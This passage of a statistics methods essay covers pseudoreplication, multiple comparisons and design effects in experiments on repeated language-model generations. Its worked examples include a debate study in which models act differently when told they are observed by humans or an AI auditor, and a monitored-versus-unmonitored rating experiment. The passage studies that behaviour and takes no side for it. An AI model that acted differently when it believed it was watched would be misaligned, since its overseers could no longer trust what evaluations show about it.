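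One of the 20 debates with the AI auditor stopped after four rounds, so the vocabulary analysis includes 19 debates for that condition and 99 in total.

These figures are enough to check the published ANOVA. For vocabulary, the between-condition sum of squares is 670 on 4 degrees of freedom, and the within-condition sum is 5,637 on 94. The mean squares are 167.6 and 60.0, and their ratio is 2.79, as published, with a p-value of 0.031.

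The variances are far from equal, however. The variance under the AI auditor (86.5) is about three times that under strict observation (29.1), so Welch's ANOVA gives strict observation a weight of 0.69 and the AI auditor 0.22. The weighted mean is 22.5% and Λ is 0.173. F_W is 3.30/1.043, or 3.16, on 4 and 46.3 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.022. Welch's test gives the stronger result because the condition with the highest mean also has the smallest variance. With only 20 debates per condition, that result depends on the vocabulary changes not being badly skewed, which can't be checked from the means and standard deviations.

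For message length, the same calculation gives an F of 20.1 on 4 and 95 degrees of freedom. Rounding of the means is enough to explain the difference from the published value of 19.55. Welch's version gives an F of 18.5 on 4 and 47.0 degrees of freedom. All three p-values are far below 0.001, so the choice of test makes no practical difference. The longest and shortest average messages differ by 41 characters, or about 3%.

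### Finding out which conditions differ

Five conditions allow ten pairwise comparisons. If each test has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 29% for large normal samples of equal size and variance, nearly six times the intended rate. If the tests were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. But the comparisons share data, because each condition appears in four of them. If the strict-observation debates scored high by luck, all four comparisons involving them would shift together. False positives therefore tend to come in clusters, which lowers the chance of getting at least one.

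Tukey's honestly significant difference (HSD) test deals with the shared data directly. It asks how large the gap between the highest and lowest of k sample means would be by chance if all the true means were equal. With n scores in each condition, it calculates:

q = (difference between two means) / √(within-condition mean square / n)

The p-value comes from the studentized range distribution, which describes the largest such gap among k conditions. Every other gap is smaller, so applying the same threshold to all pairs keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%. For the vocabulary scores, q must exceed about 3.93, or a difference of 6.8 percentage points. Only the 7.2-point gap between strict observation and the passive audience is that large.

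Tukey's test uses the pooled variance and so assumes equal variances. With unequal samples, *A Robust Procedure for Comparing Multiple Means under Heteroscedasticity in Unbalanced Designs* notes, classical procedures of this kind typically become too lenient if the smaller groups have the larger variances and too strict in the opposite case. The Games–Howell test replaces the pooled variance with the two variances of the pair:

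q = (difference between two means) / √((s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) / 2)

The Games–Howell test takes its degrees of freedom from the Welch–Satterthwaite equation and its p-value from the studentized range distribution. The p-value is therefore already corrected for multiple comparisons, and according to the documentation of the R function *games_howell_test*, users should not add another correction.

For three of the ten vocabulary comparisons, the p-values are:

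| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) | Welch's t-test, uncorrected | Tukey's HSD | Games–Howell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict observation and passive audience | 7.2 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.02 |
| Unnamed observers and passive audience | 6.5 | 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Strict observation and no observation | 4.3 | 0.048 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The difference between strict observation and no observation would look significant if a researcher tested only that pair after seeing the data. Correcting for the other nine comparisons leaves little evidence of a difference.

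*An Updated Recommendation for Multiple Comparisons* tested the 18 pairwise procedures in the statistics package SPSS. Only the four designed for unequal variances and sample sizes consistently controlled false positives, and Games–Howell had slightly more power than the other three. *The performance of robust procedures for multiple comparison tests under heteroscedasticity* found that Games–Howell limited false positives but had less power than some newer methods, including Tukey's test with standard errors that allow for unequal variances. For most purposes, though, Games–Howell is a good choice for pairwise comparisons alongside Welch's ANOVA.

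Tukey's test and the Games–Howell test control false positives on their own, so neither requires a significant F first. A researcher who only wants to compare pairs of conditions can skip the ANOVA and run one of these tests.

Correcting for all ten pairs is wasteful if only a few comparisons matter and the researcher chose them before seeing the data. Holm's method can correct for just those. It sorts their m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The comparisons don't have to be independent, and they can include contrasts between one condition and the average of several.

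Covas and Hidalgo Toledo could have planned to compare the average of the first two conditions in their table (strict observation and unnamed observers) with each of the other three. Using separate variances, the p-values would have been 0.003 against the passive audience, 0.059 against no observation and 0.33 against the AI auditor. Holm's thresholds for these are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the difference from the passive audience would have been significant, because 0.059 is above 0.025 and Holm's method stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Even a planned analysis of these debates would not have settled whether observation changes vocabulary compared with no observation.

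The evidence is weaker still for Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's claim that the observer's identity matters. They point out that the mean under the AI auditor lies between those for human observation and no observation. But it differs from the mean under strict observation by 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.3 to 7.7, which is compatible with no difference or with one in the opposite direction.

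### Why each debate is one row

Readers can use the within-group degrees of freedom in a published one-way ANOVA to work out what the researchers counted as one observation, because they equal the number of observations minus the number of conditions. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report 94 and 95, which are 99 − 5 and 100 − 5, so they used one row per debate. If they had used one row for each of their 3,971 messages, they would have had 3,966 degrees of freedom.

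Vocabulary change had to be scored once per debate, because the score compares the first round with the last. Message length could be measured for every message, but a system prompt applied to a whole debate, and each message responded to earlier ones. If one debate drifted into long technical exchanges, many of its messages would be long for the same reason, so they would not be separate pieces of evidence about the system prompt.

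If the 40 messages in a debate were independent, their average would have one-fortieth of the variance of a single message, and F would be about the same whether the researcher analyzed individual messages or debate averages. If messages from the same debate had a correlation of 0.05, the variance of that average would be about three times as large (1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95). A message-level ANOVA assumes independence, so its F would be about three times too large.

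This could change the result for the sentiment scores. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo used a program that rates the emotional tone of each message from its words, and found no significant difference between conditions (F = 1.16, p = 0.335). With one row per message and a correlation of 0.05, the same debates would give an F of about 3.4 and a p-value of about 0.008.

The same distinction applies to a larger experiment on persuasion, *To Manipulate or Not* (2026). Its dataset has 19,200 message rows, but they come from 480 independent debates.

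Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report a replication with two runs of 20 debates per condition. For three of the system prompts, the means of the two runs matched to the first decimal place (24.8% and 24.8% for strict observation, for example), and for a fourth they differed by half a point. Given the standard deviations in the main results, means from two independent runs would typically differ by one and a half to two points, and four matches this close would occur by chance roughly once in 100,000 attempts or less. It seems more likely that the two sets of debates overlap or that the summary contains an error. Until someone checks the raw data, the replication adds little to the original result.

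### One topic and one wording per condition

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo acknowledge that their only topic, AI consciousness, may be a special case. A model debating its own nature while under evaluation may respond more strongly to the observer than it would in a debate on a neutral topic.

The wording of the prompts is a separate limitation. Each kind of observer appears in only one prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the observer from the effect of the wording. The AI auditor prompt replaces human researchers with a machine, but it also removes the university and adds that no humans are observing. Any of these changes could affect vocabulary. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could also affect vocabulary, and the experiment doesn't measure how much. The paper also describes the AI auditor condition inconsistently, as monitoring by an AI system in the methods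 section but as a reworded version of a private, unobserved setting in an earlier passage.

Running more debates with the same five texts would give a more precise estimate of the mean for each text, but it would not separate the effect of the observer from the effect of the wording. Separating them requires several texts for each kind of observer, all written before the results are known.

Other debate experiments vary some of these features. *To Manipulate or Not* used two opposing wordings of its issue and ran ten debates for every combination of wording, models, assigned position and persuasion style. Researchers can use this design to check whether a result depends on the wording, though only for that issue. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) defines each debate by its motion, language and prompt condition. If the same motions appear under every condition,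 a repeated-measures ANOVA can compare the conditions within each motion.

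## Whether repeated generations are independent

Welch's t-test and one-way ANOVA both require independent scores, meaning that knowing one score doesn't help to predict another. Repeated generations can meet this requirement when the question is about fixed prompts, but can violate it when the question is about the population of prompts.

The monitored ratings average 8.0 for the tax-form prompt and 5.0 for the programming prompt. Someone who knows that the next rating is for the tax form will expect about 8, and learning that the last one was 9 gives no reason to change that guess. Statisticians call this conditional independence, meaning that the ratings are independent given the prompt. The ratings are dependent when the prompt is unknown. If a colleague secretly picks one of the two prompts by coin toss and reads out two of its ratings, and the first is an 8, the second will probably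 be close to 8 as well, because the first rating indicates which prompt was picked.

The score of generation r from prompt j is μⱼ + eⱼᵣ, where μⱼ is the prompt's true mean and eⱼᵣ is the generation's chance deviation from that mean. For a fixed prompt, μⱼ is a constant, so two scores have a covariance of zero. If the prompt is drawn at random, both scores contain the same random μⱼ, and their covariance equals the between-prompt variance. In the coin-toss example, the between-prompt variance is 2.25 and the within-prompt variance is 0.44, so two scores from the same prompt have a correlation of 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.44), or 0.84.

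### Why researchers disagree

Some researchers treat fresh generations as independent samples. Wang points out that a language model can answer the same question repeatedly with no trace of earlier attempts, whereas people can't completely forget their previous thoughts and doctors can't undo a treatment to try it again. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) also assume that repeated queries with one prompt are independent.

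Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, appears to take the opposite view. Lin warns that responses from a single model are not independent observations, and that analyzing them as if they came from separate participants is pseudoreplication.

The two views are compatible because they concern different estimands. Wang treats repeated generations as independent for a given question, and adds the variation between questions when a claim extends beyond the questions tested. Lin's warning concerns claims about models or prompts in general. To estimate one model's average score on a questionnaire, Lin also treats separately started sessions as independent units.

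Biologists have had the same argument about repeated measurements on mice. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, described an experiment in which each mouse receives two treatments twice, and counted all four measurements as independent. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, replied that this is correct if the researcher wants to know only about that mouse, because "whether a study is pseudoreplicated depends on its scope". For a claim about mice in general, the four measurements share one animal's genes, age and surroundings, and treating them as independent can produce too many false positives.

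A trivial change of wording can produce a large difference between two prompts' response distributions. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 responses to each version, the share answering "yes" was 87.0% without the dots and 94.8% with them, a gap of about 80 standard errors. (One description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not explain the whole gap.) The test correctly detected a difference between the response distributions of the two texts, but a researcher who took the result as evidence about two different questions would be badly misled.

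Helm and Priebe found the same problem in simulated market research. They gave models shopper profiles and asked whether each shopper would buy a product that a customer had described. To create a comparison with no real difference, they split 50 paraphrases of a message about sneakers into two halves. In some setups, two standard paired tests, which treated the shoppers as independent, reported a difference more than 80% of the time, compared with the nominal rate of 5%. The shoppers had all read the same paraphrases, and each paraphrase tended to shift many of their answers in the same direction. Collecting more responses per paraphrase made false positives more frequent because it measured the effects of those particular paraphrases more precisely.

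### What counts as one unit

Lin separates three levels that researchers often confuse. The unit of observation is what receives a score, usually a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or manipulates. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws conclusions. If a researcher averages 20 runs of each model and compares the averages, the unit of observation is the run, but the unit of analysis is the model.

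The term pseudoreplication comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines testing whether maple leaves rot at different rates at two depths in a lake. A researcher puts eight bags of leaves at one spot 1 meter deep and eight at one spot 10 meters deep. A t-test on the 16 bags is valid, but it only compares the two spots, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Presenting the result as a difference between depths is therefore an error, and putting more bags at the same two spots would not correct it.

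This mistake is common. Hurlbert found it in 48% of the ecological field experiments that used statistical tests. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (2010), Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one journal issue and suspected it in another 36%. In a 2018 survey, Lazic and colleagues found it in 46% of 200 animal studies.

Lazic and colleagues give three conditions for counting something as an experimental unit. The researcher must assign each unit to a condition independently and apply the condition to each one separately, and the units must not influence one another. Applied to four common designs with language models, this gives:

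| Design | Unit of observation | Experimental unit | What a test on those units can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, many fresh generations | Generation | Generation | A difference on that prompt |
| Many prompts, several generations each | Generation | Prompt, for the prompt-population question | An average difference over similar prompts |
| Conversations or multi-agent debates | Message | Whole session | A difference for the topic and setup used |
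| Two groups of models | Response | Model | A difference between kinds of model |

The one-prompt design resembles an experiment that Lazic and colleagues describe, in which a monkey sees 100 pictures in random order while an electrode records from one neuron. The 100 trials are a valid sample, but the result applies only to that neuron in that monkey. Lazic and colleagues call a hypothesis about a single neuron uninteresting. A hypothesis about a single prompt is less so, since a company may send the same prompt millions of times.

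With many prompts, whether all 400 ratings count as experimental units depends on the question. For the fixed-prompt question they do, provided that the analysis keeps track of the prompts, because the researcher could have assigned each generation to a condition separately. Jordan criticized this reasoning in the mouse experiment, and it doesn't work for the prompt-population question, where the researcher sampled only 20 prompts and the generations are repeated measurements of them.

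In a session such as one of Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's debates, the messages influence one another. Lazic and colleagues compare this to students copying from each other in an exam. Answers from one session can also be dependent without any debate. Lin treats the answers to 40 questions sent in one conversation as a cluster, like one participant's responses to 40 sentences. A researcher mainly interested in messages may be reluctant to analyze whole sessions. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, describe the same reluctance among scientists who treat pregnant rodents but want to draw conclusions about the offspring.

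Comparisons between groups of models are the easiest to overstate. Suppose a researcher tests one reasoning model and one other model, with 1,000 generations per condition, and claims that reasoning models respond more strongly to monitoring. The data may clearly show that the two models differ, but they can't show that reasoning is the cause, because any two models differ in many ways. Helm and Priebe found that even the direction of an effect could change between models of the same family. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive, and models built from the same base model are not fully independent.

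### What can go wrong with a single prompt

Even for one prompt, the way a researcher collects generations can break independence. Some problems make scores within a condition too similar, so the standard error is too small. Others shift all the scores in one condition, which biases the difference between conditions.

If a researcher asks a model for ten answers in one conversation, its earlier answers are in its context and it may repeat them. The scores then vary too little, and the test produces too many false positives. The opposite can happen if the model avoids repeating itself. Each generation should therefore start in a fresh context. Lin recommends using an API because chat websites may add memories or custom instructions. If the study needs long conversations, each conversation should be the experimental unit.

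A random seed is a number that determines the sequence of random draws used to choose tokens. If every request uses the same seed, the responses may be identical or nearly identical. If both conditions use the same list of seeds, each generation in one condition shares its random draws with its counterpart in the other, so their scores may be correlated. If the correlation is positive, Welch's test overestimates the standard error and may miss a real difference. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a new seed for every generation, or they can reuse the list deliberately and run a paired test.

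**Stored responses.** Some software saves a response and returns it when the same request arrives again. If it returned every response twice, a large sample would contain half as many independent scores as it seemed to, and the false positive rate would rise from 5% to about 17%. According to Lin, OpenAI and Anthropic don't reuse responses, but a researcher's own software might. Long responses that match word for word at a normal temperature suggest that responses are being reused. Lin suggests turning off the cache or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Turning off the cache is safer, since the Fisher example shows that tiny changes to a prompt can matter.

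With prompt caching, by contrast, the server saves its processing of the input but still generates a new response. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that prompt caching can change a model's output at temperature zero, even when requests arrive one at a time, although Lin considers it harmless. Such changes could bias a comparison if the server usually has one condition's system prompt in its cache and not the other's, so the cache settings should be the same for both.

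If a researcher runs all the monitored generations in the morning and all the unmonitored ones at night, a difference between them may come from a change in the provider's servers or software. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed. Hurlbert describes a similar problem in a laboratory experiment with eight fish tanks in a row, in which the four on the left receive a pesticide. If a light bulb dims at one end, the pesticide may appear to have an effect that the light caused.

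More generations make this problem worse. Suppose a change at the provider raises tax-form ratings by 0.1 in one condition. With ten generations per condition, that is about 0.4 standard errors and would hardly affect the p-value. With 1,000, it is nearly four standard errors, and the difference would usually be statistically significant even if the monitoring sentence had no effect.

A researcher can send requests in small blocks, each with one generation from every condition in random order, so that changes over time affect all conditions about equally. Simple randomization is usually enough for large samples, but not for a few expensive agent runs. With four runs in each of two conditions, Hurlbert's figures imply a 3% chance that simple randomization puts all the runs of one condition first, which blocks prevent.

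**Model updates.** A provider may change the model behind a name without announcing it. Lin cites research that found large changes in GPT-4's performance on several tasks between March and June 2023. If the two conditions run on different versions, the test can't separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the update. Researchers should request a specific dated version where one exists, and collect all conditions over the same period. Delays can also make a study impossible to finish, because the provider may withdraw the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks.

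To detect an update, a researcher can send the same control prompts at the start and end of the study and compare the responses. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) presents a formal test for whether an API is serving the expected model. The test requires only text samples from the API and from a trusted source, and measures how much they differ character by character or token by token (*DiFR*, 2025). A researcher could use the same approach to compare this week's responses with last week's.

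**Scoring several responses together.** An LLM judge that rates ten responses in one call may compare them with one another or fall into a scoring pattern. Lin describes a related problem with questionnaires, where a model may answer all the items as one coherent story. If each call contains responses from only one condition, unusually high or low scoring in a call affects only that condition. If a call mixes conditions, the judge may exaggerate the differences between them. It is safest to score each response in a separate call, in random order and without telling the judge which condition it came from.

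Some of these problems show up in the order of the scores. If the researcher logs the time of every request, a plot of scores against time can reveal jumps or drift within a condition. The researcher can also check the correlation between each score and the next. With 100 independent scores, this correlation should usually lie between about −0.2 and 0.2. With ten scores, the range is about three times as wide, so the check can miss even serious problems.

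### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs

Hosted models can return different texts at temperature zero because the token scores themselves can change slightly from one request to the next.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Even with this rounding, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, the routines that run a model can give exactly the same result every time for a given batch of requests. But the order of additions may change with the size of the batch, which varies with the server's load. The resulting differences in token scores are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they may lead the decoder to pick a different one.

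Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this explanation by generating 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature zero with a large Qwen model. The ordinary software produced 80 distinct responses. When the researchers switched to routines that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

These routines are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its version, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed identical outputs cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower routines. Most users of a hosted model would gain little in return for the slowdown, but researchers who run their own models can choose to accept it.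 The LMSYS software also accepts a separate seed for each request, so a study at a normal temperature can be reproducible without its generations being copies of one another.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) looks at token probabilities as well as the final text, and suggests that these numerical changes may also affect results above temperature zero. Random sampling will usually cause much more variation than these changes do, but changes in server load are still another reason to mix the conditions over time.

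Repeated runs at temperature zero are a poor basis for a t-test. Much of their variation comes from the server, so requests sent close together may vary in the same way. Repeated runs also add very little information. In the Qwen experiment, at least 920 of the 1,000 responses duplicated another, and many of the 80 distinct texts would probably have received the same score.

When the question is about the population of prompts, repeated generations help only by averaging out within-prompt variance. Suppose the between-prompt variance is 2.25, as in the coin-toss example, but the within-prompt variance is only 0.01. Averaging ten generations per prompt instead of using one reduces the variance of a prompt's score from 2.260 to 2.251. Ten generations from each of 20 prompts therefore give barely more precision than one generation from each, but a pooled analysis would treat them as 200 independent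 scores.

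## How shared prompts distort the p-value

A pooled analysis of the monitoring experiment would run Welch's t-test on 200 monitored and 200 unmonitored ratings, as though every rating came from a different prompt. To calculate how misleading the resulting p-value is, we write each score as a sum of parts, find the variance the difference in means would have if the study were repeated, and divide it by the variance that the pooled test assumes.

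### The parts of a score

The score of generation r from prompt j under condition i is:

yᵢⱼᵣ = μ + cᵢ + pⱼ + dᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ

Here μ is the overall mean and cᵢ is the average effect of the condition, which the researcher wants to estimate. The prompt effect, pⱼ, is high for a prompt that gets good ratings under every condition, such as the tax form. The prompt-by-condition effect, dᵢⱼ, is the part of a condition's effect that is specific to one prompt. If the monitoring sentence truly helps with the tax form and does nothing for the program, the dᵢⱼ terms account for the difference. Finally, eᵢⱼᵣ is the random deviation of a single generation.

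The three random parts have variances B (prompt), D (prompt-by-condition) and W (within-prompt), which add up to T. Two generations of the same prompt under the same condition share pⱼ and dᵢⱼ but have different noise, so the intraclass correlation (ICC), the proportion of variance they have in common, is (B + D)/T. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) breaks down the results of psychology experiments in the same way, with participants in place of prompts.

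Suppose each condition has P prompts and R generations per prompt. A condition's mean score averages P prompt effects with variance B, P prompt-by-condition effects with variance D, and PR noise terms with variance W. Averaging n independent terms divides their variance by n, so the variance of the mean is (B + D)/P + W/(PR). Increasing the number of generations per prompt reduces only the second term.

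In a nested design, the two conditions have no prompts in common, so the variances of their means add. The difference in means has a variance of 2(B + D)/P + 2W/(PR).

In a crossed design, a hard prompt lowers both means equally, so every pⱼ cancels when we subtract one mean from the other. For the prompt-population question, the variance of the difference is then 2D/P + 2W/(PR). For the fixed-prompt question, a repetition of the study would use the same prompts, so the dᵢⱼ would not change and the variance is only 2W/(PR).

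The pooled test treats each condition as PR independent scores with variance T, so it assumes that the difference has a variance of 2T/(PR). (The sample variance of clustered scores is on average slightly below T, by about 3% in the nested example below, which makes little difference.) Dividing each true variance by the assumed one gives:

| Design and question | True variance of the difference | Ratio to the assumed variance |
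|---|---|---|
| Nested, prompt-population question | 2(B + D)/P + 2W/(PR) | 1 + (R − 1) × ICC |
| Crossed, prompt-population question | 2D/P + 2W/(PR) | (R × D + W)/T |
| Crossed, fixed-prompt question | 2W/(PR) | W/T |

The first ratio is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a mean. A ratio of 1 means the pooled test has the right standard error. The test gives too many false positives when the ratio is above 1, and when it is below 1 the test gives too few and misses real differences.

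### One p-value, three meanings

Suppose an experiment has 20 prompts with 10 generations each, as the monitoring experiment does, and the variance is 0.6 between prompts, 0.1 for prompt-by-condition effects and 0.3 within prompts. The total variance is 1, so the ICC is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

The ratio determines the false positive rate. In the pooled test, a difference is significant when t is beyond about 1.96 in either direction. If the test used the right standard error, t would have a standard deviation of about 1 when the conditions don't differ. Its actual standard deviation is the square root of the ratio, which is 2.70 in the nested design. That puts 1.96 only 0.73 standard deviations from zero, so t is at least that far from zero 47% of the time by chance alone.

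| Design and question | Ratio | False positive rate of a 5% test | Correct p-value when the pooled test gives 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, prompt-population question | 7.3 | 47% | 0.45 |
| Crossed, prompt-population question | 1.3 | 9% | 0.07 |
| Crossed, fixed-prompt question | 0.3 | 0.03% | 0.0002 |

The last column treats the three variances as known. A pooled p-value of 0.04 could be strong evidence of a difference on the prompts tested, weak evidence of an average difference over similar prompts, or no evidence if each condition had its own prompts.

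In one-way ANOVA, the same ratios multiply the F statistic, as long as the prompt-by-condition effects are equally variable under every condition. The false positive rates are more extreme because there are more means to compare. With five conditions and the same variances, a pooled ANOVA gives a false positive 86% of the time in the nested design, and 12% of the time in the crossed design when the question is about the population of prompts.

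### Why pooling can err in either direction

Pooling distorts the standard error in two ways. It counts ten generations of one prompt as if they were ten prompts, which makes the standard error too small. In a crossed design, it also includes the differences between easy and hard prompts in the spread of the scores, which makes the standard error too large because these differences cancel out of the comparison.

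The nested design suffers only from the first mistake, and the fixed-prompt question only from the second. For the prompt-population question in a crossed design, both are present, and the first is the larger when (R − 1) × D is greater than B. In the example, B is six times D, so the two mistakes balance at seven generations per prompt:

| Generations per prompt | Nested design | Crossed design, prompt-population question |
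|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 39% | 5% |
| 10 | 47% | 9% |
| 20 | 60% | 20% |
| 100 | 82% | 54% |

In a nested design with one generation per prompt, the pooled test is correct because the scores are independent. It becomes worse as the researcher adds generations per prompt. The number of prompts doesn't appear in any of the three ratios, so testing 200 prompts instead of 20 would make the estimated difference more precise but leave the pooled test's false positive rate about the same.

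For the fixed-prompt question, the pooled test's false positive rate of 0.03% comes with low power. Suppose the monitoring sentence raises the average rating on those 20 prompts by 0.15. A test with the right standard error would detect this 78% of the time, but the pooled test would detect it only 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, a researcher using the pooled test might wrongly conclude that monitoring had no effect on those prompts.

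Prompt effects may also fail to cancel when a prompt has different numbers of generations in the two conditions. For example, the tax form might have a true mean of 8 and the program a true mean of 5 under both conditions, with ten generations of each. If half of the monitored program responses are refusals and the researcher drops them, the monitored mean rises from 6.5 to 7.0, because the easier prompt now supplies two-thirds of the ratings. Averaging within each prompt first prevents this distortion.

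### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have known about the first mistake for decades. An experiment might test whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs by showing every participant the same ten nouns and ten verbs. With enough participants, even a tiny difference between the two lists will be significant. But the ten nouns may happen to be easier than the ten verbs, and another pair of lists could give the opposite result.

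In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called this error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A factor is fixed when the study includes all the levels the researcher cares about, and random when the levels are a sample from a larger set. The fallacy is to analyze words or prompts as fixed and then draw conclusions about words or prompts outside the study.

Three years later, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases the false positive rate was at least ten times the intended one. For a 5% test, that is a rate of at least 50%, similar to the 47% in the nested example. Judd and colleagues think many failures to replicate psychology experiments have this cause.

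The same problem arose in a dispute about mathematical reasoning in language models. The GSM-Symbolic study took 100 school mathematics questions, wrote 50 variants of each with different names and numbers, and found that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants. It took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning. But the 5,000 variants were not independent, because each set of 50 came from the same question. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with an analysis that kept track of which question each variant came from, and found a significant change in only eight.

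The agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered versions of the same 100 questions. If the original questions were easier than the variants, every model would tend to do worse on the variants. Długosz and colleagues found such a difference, as the variants contained larger numbers. After they allowed for this, half of the eight changes were no longer significant.

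Researchers who compare prompts can make the opposite mistake. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that many prompting studies treat a single generation as representative of a prompt. Any difference between two prompts' outputs then includes generation noise, but the researcher may attribute the whole difference to the wording.

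### How strongly scores cluster in practice

How much pooling distorts the p-value depends on the ICC, and recent measurements have often found high values. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with five runs per problem under each of two prompt templates. LeetCode's judge marked each program as accepted or not. For the more detailed template, the median ICC across the 14 models with comparable settings was 0.744, with a range of 0.59 to 0.95. On average, about 80% of problems ended with five passes or five failures.

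Zhou and colleagues then compared three 95% confidence intervals for each model's pass rate. The first pools all 495 runs, the second is for new problems of the same kind, and the third is for the 99 problems themselves. Three of the models illustrate the range (widths in percentage points):

| Model | ICC | Pooled interval | Interval for new problems | Interval for the same 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
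| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.95 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

The pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. The formulas predict similar factors from the median ICC of 0.744. For new problems, the predicted factor is the square root of the design effect, √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99. For the fixed set, it is the square root of T/W, √(1/(1 − 0.744)) = 1.98. In simulations based on these three kinds of score pattern, pooled 95% intervals contained the true pass rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

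Zhou and colleagues also tested whether neighboring models in their ranking of 16 differed. For 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs, they could not tell from the data which model was better. One such pair was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, with pass rates of 59.6% and 59.0%. Zhou and colleagues warn that pooled intervals would make a ranking like this look more certain than it is.

That warning applies better to the individual scores than to the comparisons. All the models attempted the same problems, so any comparison between two models is crossed, and the two mistakes of pooling work against each other. A pooled test on the published pass rates separates the same three pairs as the correct analysis. This is partly luck, because the balance depends on the number of runs and on how differently the models respond to each problem. Still, it shows that a factor of two for one model's score doesn't carry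 over to a difference between models.

The ICC in this study may be higher than in others because Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 and relatively few problems were of middling difficulty. Raising the temperature doesn't always remove the clustering, though. For *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models at a temperature of 0.7. Each model judged whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with reference answers, repeating every item ten times under each of three prompts. On the part of the test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ICCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Zhang and Martinez calculated these separately for correct and incorrect answers, so the difference between the two groups doesn't inflate them.

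Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative:

effective number = R / (1 + (R − 1) × ICC)

By this measure, ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Even for the least consistent model, ten more ratings would raise the figure only from 1.81 to 1.89. Across both parts of the test, treating the ten ratings as independent typically made the standard error about 2.7 times too small.

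This applies only to inferences about the population of prompts, though Zhang and Martinez present it as evidence that repeated ratings are not independent. In their own statistical model, ten ratings of one item still count as ten independent ratings for estimating how a model judges that item.

ICCs can be much lower, but a low ICC does not make pooling safe if each prompt has many generations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with an ICC of 0.1, where the design effect is 1.9 with ten generations per prompt and 3.4 with 25. In a nested comparison, these design effects raise the false positive rate of a 5% test to about 16% and 29%.

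In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked each of four models 120 questions five times, such as who is the best real estate agent in a given city, and recorded whether each response named a person. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between responses to the same question was 0.258. With 20 responses per question, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

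The design effect correction suits a comparison between real estate and insurance, because each question concerns only one of them. Żatuchin notes that it would correct in the wrong direction for comparisons between the four models, which all answered the same questions, because it would widen an interval that may already be too wide.

The same caution applies to *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), which measured flattery and undue agreement in eight Gemini models. Its main tests treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. With an ICC of 0.171 and about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect is 5.15 and the effective sample size is about 1,716. But every prompt ran with every model and every system prompt, so 1,716 is not the right sample size for comparing models or system prompts either. Keough also reran the comparison with the 350 prompts as pairs, which accounts for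 the crossed design directly.

### When every simulated shopper reads the same paraphrases

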